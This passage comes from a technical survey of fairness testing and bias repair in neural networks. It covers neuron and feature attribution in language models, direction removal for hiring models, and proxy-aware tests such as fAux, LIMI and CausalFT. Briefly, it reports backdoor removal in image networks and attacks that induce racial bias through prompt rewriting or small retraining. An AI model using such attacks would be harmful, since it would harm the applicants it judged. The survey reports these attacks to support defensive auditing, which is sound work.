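A repair can remove bias from a network's decisions by changing neurons that didn't cause it. Suppose the loan example has a third neuron, C, that outputs 1 for women and 0 for men. Its outgoing weight is zero, so it has no effect on any decision. A search that raised this weight to 6 would give women the same bonus that A and B give men. If it also raised the approval threshold from 5 to 11, the network would approve exactly the people with savings of 5 or more. The decisions would be the same as with A and B switched off, but A and B, the source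 of the bias, would be unchanged.

The studies of NeuronFair and DICE had no control with randomly chosen neurons. Sun and colleagues included one for CARE, using the same search, the same number of neurons and the same α. They also let the search adjust every neuron in the network. The averages for the six fairness cases are:

| Neurons adjusted | Reduction in group gap | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
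| Chosen by CARE | 61.9% | 1.5 points |
| Chosen at random | 73.7% | 11.8 points |
| Chosen by gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 points |
| All | 67.8% | 20.1 points |

Repairing randomly chosen neurons reduced the gap more than repairing the ones CARE identified. CARE's advantage was that it preserved accuracy, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that its localisation is effective.

The extra fairness from repairing random neurons may be worth very little. On Census, those repairs left accuracies between 74% and 78%, and a network that predicted a low income for everyone would score about 76%. Such a network has no gap, so the search may have moved towards giving everyone the same answer. A useful comparison would measure the gaps when all the repairs have equal accuracy.

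CARE may also preserve accuracy for reasons unrelated to bias. In these networks, a neuron in the second hidden layer has 64 incoming weights and one in the fifth has 8. Two selections of 13 neurons can therefore differ greatly in how many weights the search can change, and Sun and colleagues did not match the selections by number of weights.

The evidence for CARE is much stronger for backdoors, which are hidden responses that make an image network give a chosen label whenever a small mark appears in the picture. Adjusting the neurons CARE selected cut the attack's success rate by 99.5% on average, while adjusting random neurons cut it by 6.4%. This shows that CARE's localisation can find neurons that matter for a specific fault, but it doesn't show that the method can do so for discrimination.

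The closest test of FairFLRep's choice of weights is a comparison with a hybrid that chooses weights by Arachne's method and then runs the same fairness search. FairFLRep was fairer than the hybrid in seven of the 32 gender comparisons and tied with it in 23. Most of its advantage over plain Arachne therefore seems to come from what the search minimises rather than from which weights are chosen. Openja and colleagues had no baseline with randomly chosen weights, so even Arachne's choice may add little.

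Dasu and colleagues compared simulated annealing with an exhaustive search on a small Census network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The exhaustive search tried switching off all 43 million sets of four to nine neurons, which took 60 hours. They did this for five versions of the network. Between 93% and 99.8% of the sets failed the F1 limit, so switching off neurons at random would rarely produce an acceptable repair. Simulated annealing took one hour per version. It found the best possible set in two versions and came within 0.08 percentage points of the best gap in the other three.

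The same experiment shows why a set's success is weak evidence that its neurons cause the bias. In one version, 11 different sets tied for the best result, and in another, nearly 44,000 came very close to the best, so the set that the search returns is only one of many that would work. A neuron's presence in almost all of the good sets would be much stronger evidence that it contributes to the bias, but Dasu and colleagues do not report which neurons the sets had in common.

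## Neurons and learned features behind social bias in language models

The repair tools in the last section worked on classifiers that mostly had a few hundred hidden neurons and a gender column whose value could be flipped. Language models are far larger and infer gender or race from names, pronouns and wording. ADF's gradient-guided word substitution can find comments whose label depends on such words, but it doesn't identify the units responsible. Two 2024 papers started the approaches that later work builds on. One scores single neurons, and the other scores features that a second network learns from the activations.

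Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to it, so it carries information from the first layer to the last. Within a layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each token separately. The neurons in most of these studies are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible word.

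### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words. They used 193,800 prompts of the type "The gender of this lonely person is ___" and compared the probabilities of two words, such as "female" and "male". They treat the gap between these probabilities as the bias. If a neuron w has the activation w̄ on a prompt, its score is

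IG²(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ (∂|P(d₁ | αw̄) − P(d₂ | αw̄)| / ∂w) dα

Here P(d₁ | αw̄) is the probability of the first group's word when the neuron is held at a fraction α of its activation. The formula averages the gradient of the gap as the neuron goes from zero to its actual value, then multiplies by that value. Liu and colleagues approximate this average with a sum over 20 steps.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the gap is 0.10 + 0.05w² when the neuron is held at w. The gap is then 0.30 at the actual activation and 0.10 at zero, a difference of 0.20. The gradient is 0.1w, which averages 0.1 between 0 and 2, so the exact score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.20. Approximating that average with twenty steps gives a score of 0.21. Using only the gradient at the actual activation would give 2 × 0.2 = 0.40, twice the true effect.

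The exact score equals the gap at the neuron's actual value minus the gap at zero. It therefore estimates how switching off that one neuron would change the gap, which makes it closer to an intervention than NeuronFair's activation difference is. Like other single-neuron tests, it can miss neurons that duplicate each other. It also gives a score of zero to a neuron that shifts the model from favouring "male" by 0.2 to favouring "female" by 0.2, because the gap is an absolute value and is the same at both ends.

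To reduce bias, Liu and colleagues zeroed every neuron that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They first checked the selection on FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had retrained on counter-stereotypical text. For gender with negative adjectives, zeroing the chosen neurons cut the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect, which is unsurprising because the chosen neurons were selected by their estimated effect on the gap.

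### Results on StereoSet

StereoSet is a harder test because its sentences were not used in the selection. Each item fills a blank in a sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with a stereotypical word ("soft"), an anti-stereotypical word ("determined") and a word that makes the sentence meaningless ("fish"). The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful sentence to the meaningless one, so 100 is ideal.

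| Model | Stereotype score, before and after | Language score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 → 52.8 | 87.3 → 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 → 57.4 | 91.7 → 91.4 |
| FairBERTa | 58.6 → 53.4 | 91.9 → 91.1 |

Zeroing the neurons removed 40% to 60% of the score's excess over 50 and lowered language ability by less than one point. For RoBERTa, zeroing worked slightly better than the retraining that produced FairBERTa. A model that scores 50 can still hold stereotypes, because strong preferences in opposite directions can balance out.

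It was essential to score neurons by their effect on the gap between the probabilities of the two groups' words. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues used ordinary integrated gradients to find the neurons that raise the probability of either group's word, and zeroed all of them. RoBERTa's stereotype score fell to 53.8, but its language score fell to 30.6, meaning it usually preferred meaningless sentences to meaningful ones.

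In BERT, the method selected an average of about 15 neurons for ethnicity and about one for gender. Different wordings of the same prompt shared most of their neurons, but different pairs of groups or types of adjective shared almost none. Liu and colleagues take the overlap between wordings as evidence that the neurons encode bias rather than grammar. The lack of overlap between groups and adjective types suggests that each set of neurons covers only a narrow association.

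Most of the neurons were in the last three of 12 layers. FairBERTa had about as many of these neurons on average as RoBERTa (10.1 and 10.4), but 26% of them were in the first two layers, compared with 3% in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues suggest that retraining reduced bias by moving these neurons away from the output. The cut-off for selecting neurons is a fraction of the highest score, so the method would select the same neurons if every score halved. The counts could therefore be similar even if the amount of bias changed.

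In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) also found small sets of such neurons in BERT models. They wrote ten prompts for each of 1,018 stereotypes and looked for neurons that mattered consistently across the prompts. They report that suppressing these neurons markedly reduced stereotypes and had little effect on tasks such as detecting incivility in developers' messages.

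### Larger models and the cost of suppression

The method also works on instruction-following models, but the side effects can be much larger. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) applied it to three models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They removed the absolute value and subtracted the probability of the less stereotypical answer from that of the more stereotypical one, so the sign shows whether a neuron shifts the model toward the more or the less stereotypical answer.

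They compared it with a method that looks for neurons that are active mainly on one kind of biased text. Like an activation difference, this second criterion ignores a neuron's effect on the answer. The test was BBQ, a set of questions about two people in which the context is too vague to support an answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotypical answers among those naming a person − 1)

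| Model | Bias score | After suppression by activity | After suppression by gap gradients | General accuracy, before and after gap-gradient suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

Suppressing neurons chosen by their effect on the answer worked better in all three models than suppressing those chosen by activation differences. This supports the argument against using activation differences, but the unbiased sentences came from Wikipedia, so the activation method may have picked out neurons that respond to writing style.

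Llama's bias fell by 85%, but its general accuracy also fell by ten points. A model that guessed at random would have a bias score of zero, because it would choose the stereotyped person as often as the other one. Some of Llama's improvement could therefore come from damage to the model, and the smaller improvements in Gemma and Olmo may better show what suppression achieves.

Gamboa and colleagues also found the top 500 neurons for each language and each type of bias. In Llama, English and Chinese shared 31% of these neurons, while in Olmo, Chinese and Filipino shared only 7%. A repair based on English prompts could therefore miss much of the bias in other languages. The overlap between types of bias was higher, at 11% to 81%. Random sets of 500 neurons would share less than 1%. Liu and colleagues had found almost no overlap within a type of bias, perhaps because they selected so few neurons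 each time.

In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) strengthened neurons instead of suppressing them. They asked models questions such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and used integrated gradients to find which neurons to strengthen, namely those behind the correct answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the size of the BBQ gender bias score from 0.034 to 0.003, while CRISPR, a method that removes bias neurons, reduced it to 0.023. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 57.8% to 54.9% with strengthening and to between 46.6% and 50.0% with CRISPR, depending on the type of bias it targeted. Strengthening an equal number of random neurons worked much less well.

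The strengthened neurons help the model recognise bias, and no one claims they cause it, so this repair doesn't identify the cause either. The starting score of 0.034 is also far below the 0.47 that Gamboa and colleagues measured on the same model. They covered more languages and types of bias, so scores from different studies aren't comparable even when the studies name the same model and benchmark.

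### Signals that bypass the missing neurons

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, disputes that stereotypes are located in a few neurons. In GPT-2 Small, some units were hundreds of thousands of times more active on stereotypical sentences than on the alternatives. Zeroing the top 100 of each type, one at a time, lowered the likelihood of the stereotype by 0.03% or less on average, and raised it in 41% to 51% of cases. Ratios this large probably come from dividing by activations close to zero, so they are a poor measure of importance.

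D'Souza then trained a separate classifier to identify the stereotypical sentence in a pair from the attention heads' activations. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the units lowered its accuracy to chance. But zeroing the most important units in the language models themselves hardly changed their preferences. GPT-2's stereotype score went from 56.0 to 55.9, and Llama's from 58.2 to 57.7.

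D'Souza proposes the residual stream as the explanation. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so a stereotype already present in the word representations can reach the output without passing through the removed units. Later attention heads can also copy it back in. In a toy example from the thesis, removing the chosen units halves the signal, and the other half still reaches the output.

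This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues than it seems. D'Souza chose units by how well they distinguish stereotypical sentences, while Liu and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the model's answer. The classifier also did just as well on GPT-2's word representations before any layer had processed them. It may have been recognising words such as "dirty", which would reveal little about how the model forms its preferences.

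### Features that people can judge

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore replaced neurons with learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the current text, which is usually zero. The term b is the same for every text, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which was 1% to 15% of the variance. The dictionary had 64 times as many features as x has numbers, so a feature can be much more specific than a neuron.

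Their test case was a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, that reads a biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could learn gender and still get every answer right. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, using integrated gradients, and keep those with a large effect.
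2. Have a person inspect the text that activates each feature and the words it promotes.
3. Set every feature judged irrelevant to the profession to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

Marks and colleagues themselves judged which of the 67 features to keep. They kept 12 and removed 55, including some that promote language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column below shows how accurately the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The next two columns are calculated from the published averages, which is possible because the four groups are the same size.

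| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

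The original classifier misclassified three out of four female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. Removing neurons did much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose them. They abandoned a version in which people judged the neurons, because almost none were interpretable. However, removing a given number of neurons isn't equivalent to removing the same number of features. In a separate grammar task, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

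Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing in advance what they are. This experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because the judges had designed the data and knew that gender was the problem. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the task with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter and improved accuracy in classifying professions by a further 1.7%.

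Features separate concepts less cleanly in realistic tasks. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two Gemma 2 models for features that predict a patient's race from hospital notes. The best one was active on "African American", but also on cocaine use and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

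When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace found that removal worked less well when the models had to reason about real patients' notes. Removing a feature that combines race with cocaine use also removes some medical information.

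### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

A third approach removes a direction from the residual stream, however many neurons or features contribute to it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied it to résumé screening in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in some tests), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 in two sizes, and Mistral Small 24B.

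The four open models had racial gaps in interview rates below 2% when given a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Adding the company's name, location and a description of its culture raised Mistral's gap from 2% to 11%, and the largest gap in any model was 12%. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from the company description. The models' stated reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for identical résumés that got opposite decisions.

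To find the direction for gender, they averaged the activations for men and for women in a separate set of invented scenarios. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. If u is this direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit changes each activation vector v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and men average 4 along this direction while women average 2, so the midpoint b is 3. A candidate with v = (5, 2.5) has v·u = 5. The edit subtracts 2u, giving (3.8, 0.9), whose value along u is 3. It moves every candidate to 3 along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks do this for race and gender at every token in every layer. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma 3 models unusable.

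The edit needs access to the activations, so they tested it only on the four open models. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The directions came from data with explicit signals, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, which deleting names would miss.

| Model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt |
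|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting bias, but that can't easily explain a rise of 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the overall rate by six points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another six. The edit probably also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient for reasons unrelated to either gap. The gap is a net figure, like the group gaps reported for CARE, so the share of pairs with different decisions could be higher than the gap.

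Later audits found bias in the same direction but of different sizes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs each. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates by at most 3 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when reading Japanese résumés. Telling the models to ignore gender failed in all five, but removing the name almost eliminated the effect. Where names are the only clue, deleting them is a simpler remedy than editing the model.

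### Fair decisions from a model that still represents race

A model can pass every test on counterfactual pairs and still carry the information needed to discriminate. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates didn't differ by race, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

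Adding this difference to the activations in a middle layer reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. Differences taken from late layers had little effect when added there, but they also worked when added to the middle. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model keeps information about race and learns not to act on it. The effect occurred mainly in one direction, which was opposite in Gemma and Qwen 2.5. They added between 5 and 40 times the average difference between the groups, so the reversals show that a large intervention can change the model's decisions, but not how it treats ordinary applicants.

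More practical attacks also worked, such as having another language model rewrite the prompt, without making it ask for discrimination, until Gemma treated Black applicants worse. Retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer also produced consistent bias, so a developer who adapts a fair model for a new purpose would need to test it again. Using sparse autoencoders, Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial difference to particular features, which suggests that removing a few features would not have eliminated it.

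Removing a direction may also leave information behind, because the edit only equalises the groups along a straight line. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) develops a method for attributes that a model encodes nonlinearly. It warns that removing too little can give a false sense of protection, and that an attribute may be entangled with information the task needs.

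## fAux, LIMI and causal perturbation: whether the test cases describe possible people

The hiring models in the last section could infer race from membership of a college's alumni group. Tabular data contains similar clues, but the usual test for discriminatory instances changes only the protected attribute. The test can therefore compare people who could not exist, and a network can pass it while using a stand-in for race, such as a postcode.

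### Husbands who are women

The search can create an impossible person even before it changes a protected attribute. ADF's clipping turned a person of unknown origin into one from country 39, and Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, mention test cases in which a 10-year-old is approved for a loan. Changing the protected attribute can also turn a possible person into an impossible one. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists unrealistic tests and false positives among the difficulties of changing protected attributes.

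In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured the problem on a classifier that predicts income from Census data. One test case was a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose relationship status is "husband". Changing only his sex moved the prediction from above $50,000 to below, which counts as discrimination under the usual test. But the new record describes a female husband. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction went back above $50,000.

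They checked 100 random test cases by hand in this way and report that the simple flip had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. These rates fit 100 cases only if 49 were fair after the adjustment and 51 were discriminatory. The flip wrongly flagged 10 of the 49 and missed 14 of the 51. Its total of 47 flagged cases was close to the correct 51, but it was wrong about 24 of the 100 cases.

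The exact rates may not hold for neural networks, because the tool supports only simpler models such as decision trees. The share of discriminatory cases is also far higher than the few per cent that random sampling usually finds for sex on Census.

Adjusting the other features also requires someone to decide what should change. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to edit a man's record so that it described a comparable woman whom the classifier would treat worse. Nine succeeded, changing between two and seven features. Classmates rated the results 12 times. They judged the new person possible every time, but six times they judged her too different from the original man. The students also disagreed about whether a separated person could still be a husband or wife.

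Current practice is mixed. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) updates dependent features along with the flipped attribute when it tests symbolic programs, but for neural networks it also uses a version of Themis.

### A network that never sees race

Suppose a neural network decides loans using an applicant's savings, in thousands, and whether they live in the north or south of a city. It adds 2 to the savings of anyone in the north and approves totals of at least 5. Savings are spread evenly from 0 to 9 among both green and purple applicants, but 80% of green applicants live in the north, compared with 20% of purple applicants.

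The network approves 70% of applicants in the north and 50% in the south, which works out to 66% of green applicants and 54% of purple ones. Race isn't an input, so flipping it changes nothing. The network therefore has no discriminatory instances, and every search in the earlier sections would find none.

A different definition, counterfactual fairness, compares each applicant with the person they would have been if their race were different. With a different race, a purple applicant in the south with savings of 4 might have lived in the north and been approved. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that this definition is indistinguishable from ordinary individual fairness if one ignores the links between features.

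Working out what a person's record would have been if their race were different normally requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. The tester infers the person's hidden background factors from the record, changes race, and recalculates everything that depends on it. This usually assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, which *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes as difficult to test.

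*FlipTest* (2019) uses optimal transport instead of a causal model, matching members of one group to members of the other while keeping the total difference between them small. On law school data, these pairs gave nearly the same result as counterfactuals from a causal model, which is encouraging but is only one comparison.

### fAux: do the two gradients point the same way?

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, use gradients to look for proxies. They train a second network, the auxiliary model, to predict the protected attribute from the features the tested network receives. They treat a decision as unfair if the changes that make a person look more like a member of one group also change the decision.

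Their criterion, the local independence criterion, is

|∂f/∂c| ≤ δ

where f is the tested network's output, c the protected attribute and δ a tolerance. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂c is the input gradient ∇f multiplied by ∂x/∂c, the rate at which a person's features would change with c. A causal model would supply that second factor. Castiglione and colleagues estimate it from the auxiliary model a instead, using the smallest change in the features that raises a by one. The score becomes

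|∇f · ∇a| / |∇a|²

Suppose the loan network above receives a continuous neighbourhood index instead of north or south. For one applicant, the tested network's gradient is 0.2 for savings and 0.4 for neighbourhood. The auxiliary model's gradient is 0 for savings and 0.5 for neighbourhood. The score is (0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.8. A network that used only savings would score zero.

fAux works only if its auxiliary model captures how the features relate to race, and if people of different races differ along the direction of that model's gradient. It also estimates the effect of belonging to another group from the effect of a tiny change in the features. Because the auxiliary model learns correlations, it can't separate a feature that race influences from one that merely varies with race. It also can't determine whether a lender is entitled to use income, which differs between men and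 women but also affects repayment.

Another weakness of the formula is that it divides by the square of the auxiliary gradient, so a small auxiliary gradient *raises* the score. In the diagram Castiglione and colleagues use to explain the method, a decision is fair if either gradient is small. If the auxiliary gradient for neighbourhood were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the score would be 8 instead of 0.8. The gradient could be this small whenever the auxiliary model is very confident about someone's race.

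One variant fixes this by scaling both gradients to length 1, which gives 0.89 in either case. But the scaling also removes the size of the effect, so a network whose output hardly changes can score as high as one whose output changes a lot. Another variant replaces both gradients with integrated gradients.

To test the method against known answers, they built synthetic data from pairs of real datasets. One dataset supplied the label and the other the protected attribute, and they sampled records so that the two correlated. Generative models of both datasets let them produce a true counterfactual for every record. The tested networks never received the protected attribute. Each column of the table gives average precision over four datasets, where 1 means a test ranks every discriminatory record above every fair one.

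| Test | Two sets of features side by side | Features multiplied together |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity weighted by a linear model | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| FlipTest | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| fAux, basic | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| fAux, scaled gradients | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| fAux, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Criterion with the true ∂x/∂c | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row shows that the criterion works when the relation between features and attribute is known. The basic version of fAux nearly matches that row's results when the proxies are in separate columns, but does worse than both rivals when they aren't. Castiglione and colleagues write that all versions of fAux beat the weighted similarity measure in every experiment, but the basic version does worse than that measure on all four mixed datasets.

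All these datasets had a strong or moderate link between label and attribute. In a wider set of runs, fAux was little better than guessing when the link was weak. It also did worse when the auxiliary model was inaccurate or the tested network had very large gradients.

The correct results of a fairness test are unknown on real data, so the fAux paper compares ordinary networks with networks trained to be fair. On Census and Bank Marketing, fAux separated the two more clearly than the competing methods. The paper also reports that fAux with integrated gradients ranked proxy features better than FlipTest on three real datasets. But that ranking uses only the auxiliary model's gradient, so it shows which features reveal the protected attribute, not which ones the tested network relies on.

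Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, multiply the same two gradients but take absolute values first and don't divide. A small gradient therefore gives a small score, as it should, but opposite effects can't cancel. If two features both rise with c, and the network adds 0.4 for one and subtracts 0.4 for the other, its output stays the same but the score is high. Maughan et al. also warn of false positives from correlations that aren't causal. They designed the method to monitor a classifier in use, where it needs the network's weights but not the applicant's race.

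### LIMI: searching among plausible records

LIMI, the tool by Xiao and colleagues, addresses impossible people and leaves proxies aside. It relies on a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which a generator learns to produce records that the other network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a person. LIMI searches among the latent vectors and never edits a record's features directly:

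1. Generate a million people and run the tested classifier on them.
2. Keep those on whom the classifier is confident, balance the two labels, and fit a straight boundary w · z + b = 0 between their latent vectors z, with w scaled to length 1.
3. Move each latent vector onto this boundary in one step: z₀ = z − (w · z + b)w.
4. Add two more candidates, 0.3 to either side of z₀, because the real decision boundary is curved.
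5. Generate a person from each of the three, flip the protected attribute, and stop at the first discriminatory instance.

LIMI needs no gradients, so it also works on black-box classifiers that return probabilities. The imitated boundary helps, since replacing it with a random one reduced the average number of instances on Census from 56,637 to 8,418.

To measure naturalness, Xiao and colleagues compared the distribution of each column and the relation between each pair of columns in the generated instances with those in the original data. They averaged the two results into a score from 0 to 100%. The table shows averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and the counts are for one hour of testing.

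| Tool | Discriminatory instances | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 7,987 | 69.1% |
| EIDIG | 8,222 | 69.0% |
| NeuronFair | 8,301 | 69.4% |
| LIMI | 149,711 | 81.3% |

The difference in counts probably overstates LIMI's advantage over ADF. For gender on Census, LIMI found 42 instances a second in this study and ADF found 3.2, a 13-fold difference. Zhang and colleagues originally reported that ADF found 1,000 in 79 seconds, or nearly 13 a second, which would make LIMI only about three times as fast.

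The naturalness score describes a whole set of records, so a set can score well and still contain some impossible people. A perfect score is also the wrong target. If a network discriminated only against part-time workers, the people it discriminated against would look quite different from the population, and an accurate list of them would score poorly. A better standard would be the score of the real records that turn out to be discriminatory, which Xiao and colleagues don't report.

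LIMI still flips only the protected attribute, so it can generate a plausible record of a husband and compare it with one whose sex is female but who is still listed as a husband. Xiao and colleagues defend this by reporting that protected attributes have an average correlation of 0.05 to 0.10 with other features, but a low average can hide a very strong link, such as the one between sex and "husband". Their version for photographs changes gender by reflecting the latent vector across a second boundary, which can also alter other features of the face. They didn't try this step on tabular data, where it might turn husbands into wives.

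### Causal perturbation: choosing which features to leave alone

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, use links between features to guide existing tools. Their framework, CausalFT, has four steps:

1. Build a causal graph from the training data with LiNGAM, a method that assumes linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed.
2. Find the unprotected features that the protected attribute directly affects, and pick the one with the strongest estimated effect. For gender on Census this is relationship status.
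3. Run the original tool, but let the two people in a pair differ in this feature as well as in the protected attribute, and keep both features fixed while changing the rest.
4. If the resulting pair differs in both, look for a record in the test data that differs from one of the two people only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision.

In one CausalFT example, the search finds a separated man and a married woman who get different predictions. The repair step replaces him with a married man, whose prediction also differs from hers. The final pair therefore meets the usual definition of discrimination, and the causal link only guides the search. CausalFT would still find nothing wrong with the postcode network.

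Du and Chen added CausalFT to six tools: ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, Symbolic Generation (SG) and two black-box tools, ExpGA and BREAM. The table shows the average number of discriminatory instances among 10,000 generated inputs for one of their neural networks. The Crime dataset has 2,215 records.

| Tool | Census, gender | Crime, race |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 2,720 → 2,840 | 2,590 → 2,780 |
| EIDIG | 3,080 → 3,010 | 2,700 → 2,840 |
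| NeuronFair | 3,250 → 3,610 | 2,660 → 3,090 |
| SG | 2,260 → 2,480 | 1,900 → 2,540 |
| ExpGA | 2,670 → 2,490 | 2,080 → 2,370 |
| BREAM | 2,500 → 2,660 | 2,120 → 2,570 |

Across eight datasets, four kinds of model and three measures, CausalFT improved the results significantly in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. Two of the three measures are gaps between groups among the generated inputs, so they depend on which inputs a tool chooses. The counts in the table are therefore more informative. Ten of the 12 comparisons there show gains, mostly modest ones. In the other two, EIDIG and ExpGA found fewer instances for gender on Census.

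Choosing the feature by causal effect worked better than choosing it by correlation in 831 comparisons. The two methods picked the same feature in another 432, so the causal choice did better nearly every time they differed. Du and Chen didn't try a randomly chosen feature, which would show how much of the gain comes from letting pairs differ in one more way.

The word "causal" also needs caution, because in the graph for Census, age affects gender through marital status, and getting married doesn't change a person's gender. The graph stays much the same when the researchers resample the data, but this shows only that it is stable, not that it is right. A wrong graph does little harm here because it only guides the search, but it would matter if the verdict depended on it.

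CausalFT should also make the tests more realistic, because Du and Chen state that one member of every pair must come from the test data. Their counts don't fit this rule. German Credit has 1,000 records, 300 of them for testing, and gender has two values, so at most 300 pairs that differ only in gender can include a test record. They count about 2,440 even without CausalFT, so it is unclear how many pairs include a real person.

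### What the simple flip is still good for

The simple flip takes little computation and needs no causal model. Its result is also easy to interpret, because if two inputs differ only in gender and get different outputs, the network's output depends on gender, however unlikely the inputs are. Du and Chen add that ruling out unusual people can itself be unfair, for example to a very young person who has already graduated from university.

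This is usually enough for debugging. A developer who finds that the income classifier treats female husbands differently has learned that it uses sex, and can investigate or remove that input. But this kind of test can't detect proxies. If the developer removes the input, the test will find no discriminatory instances, even though the proxies remain. So the developer also needs a test such as fAux, or at least a comparison of approval rates.

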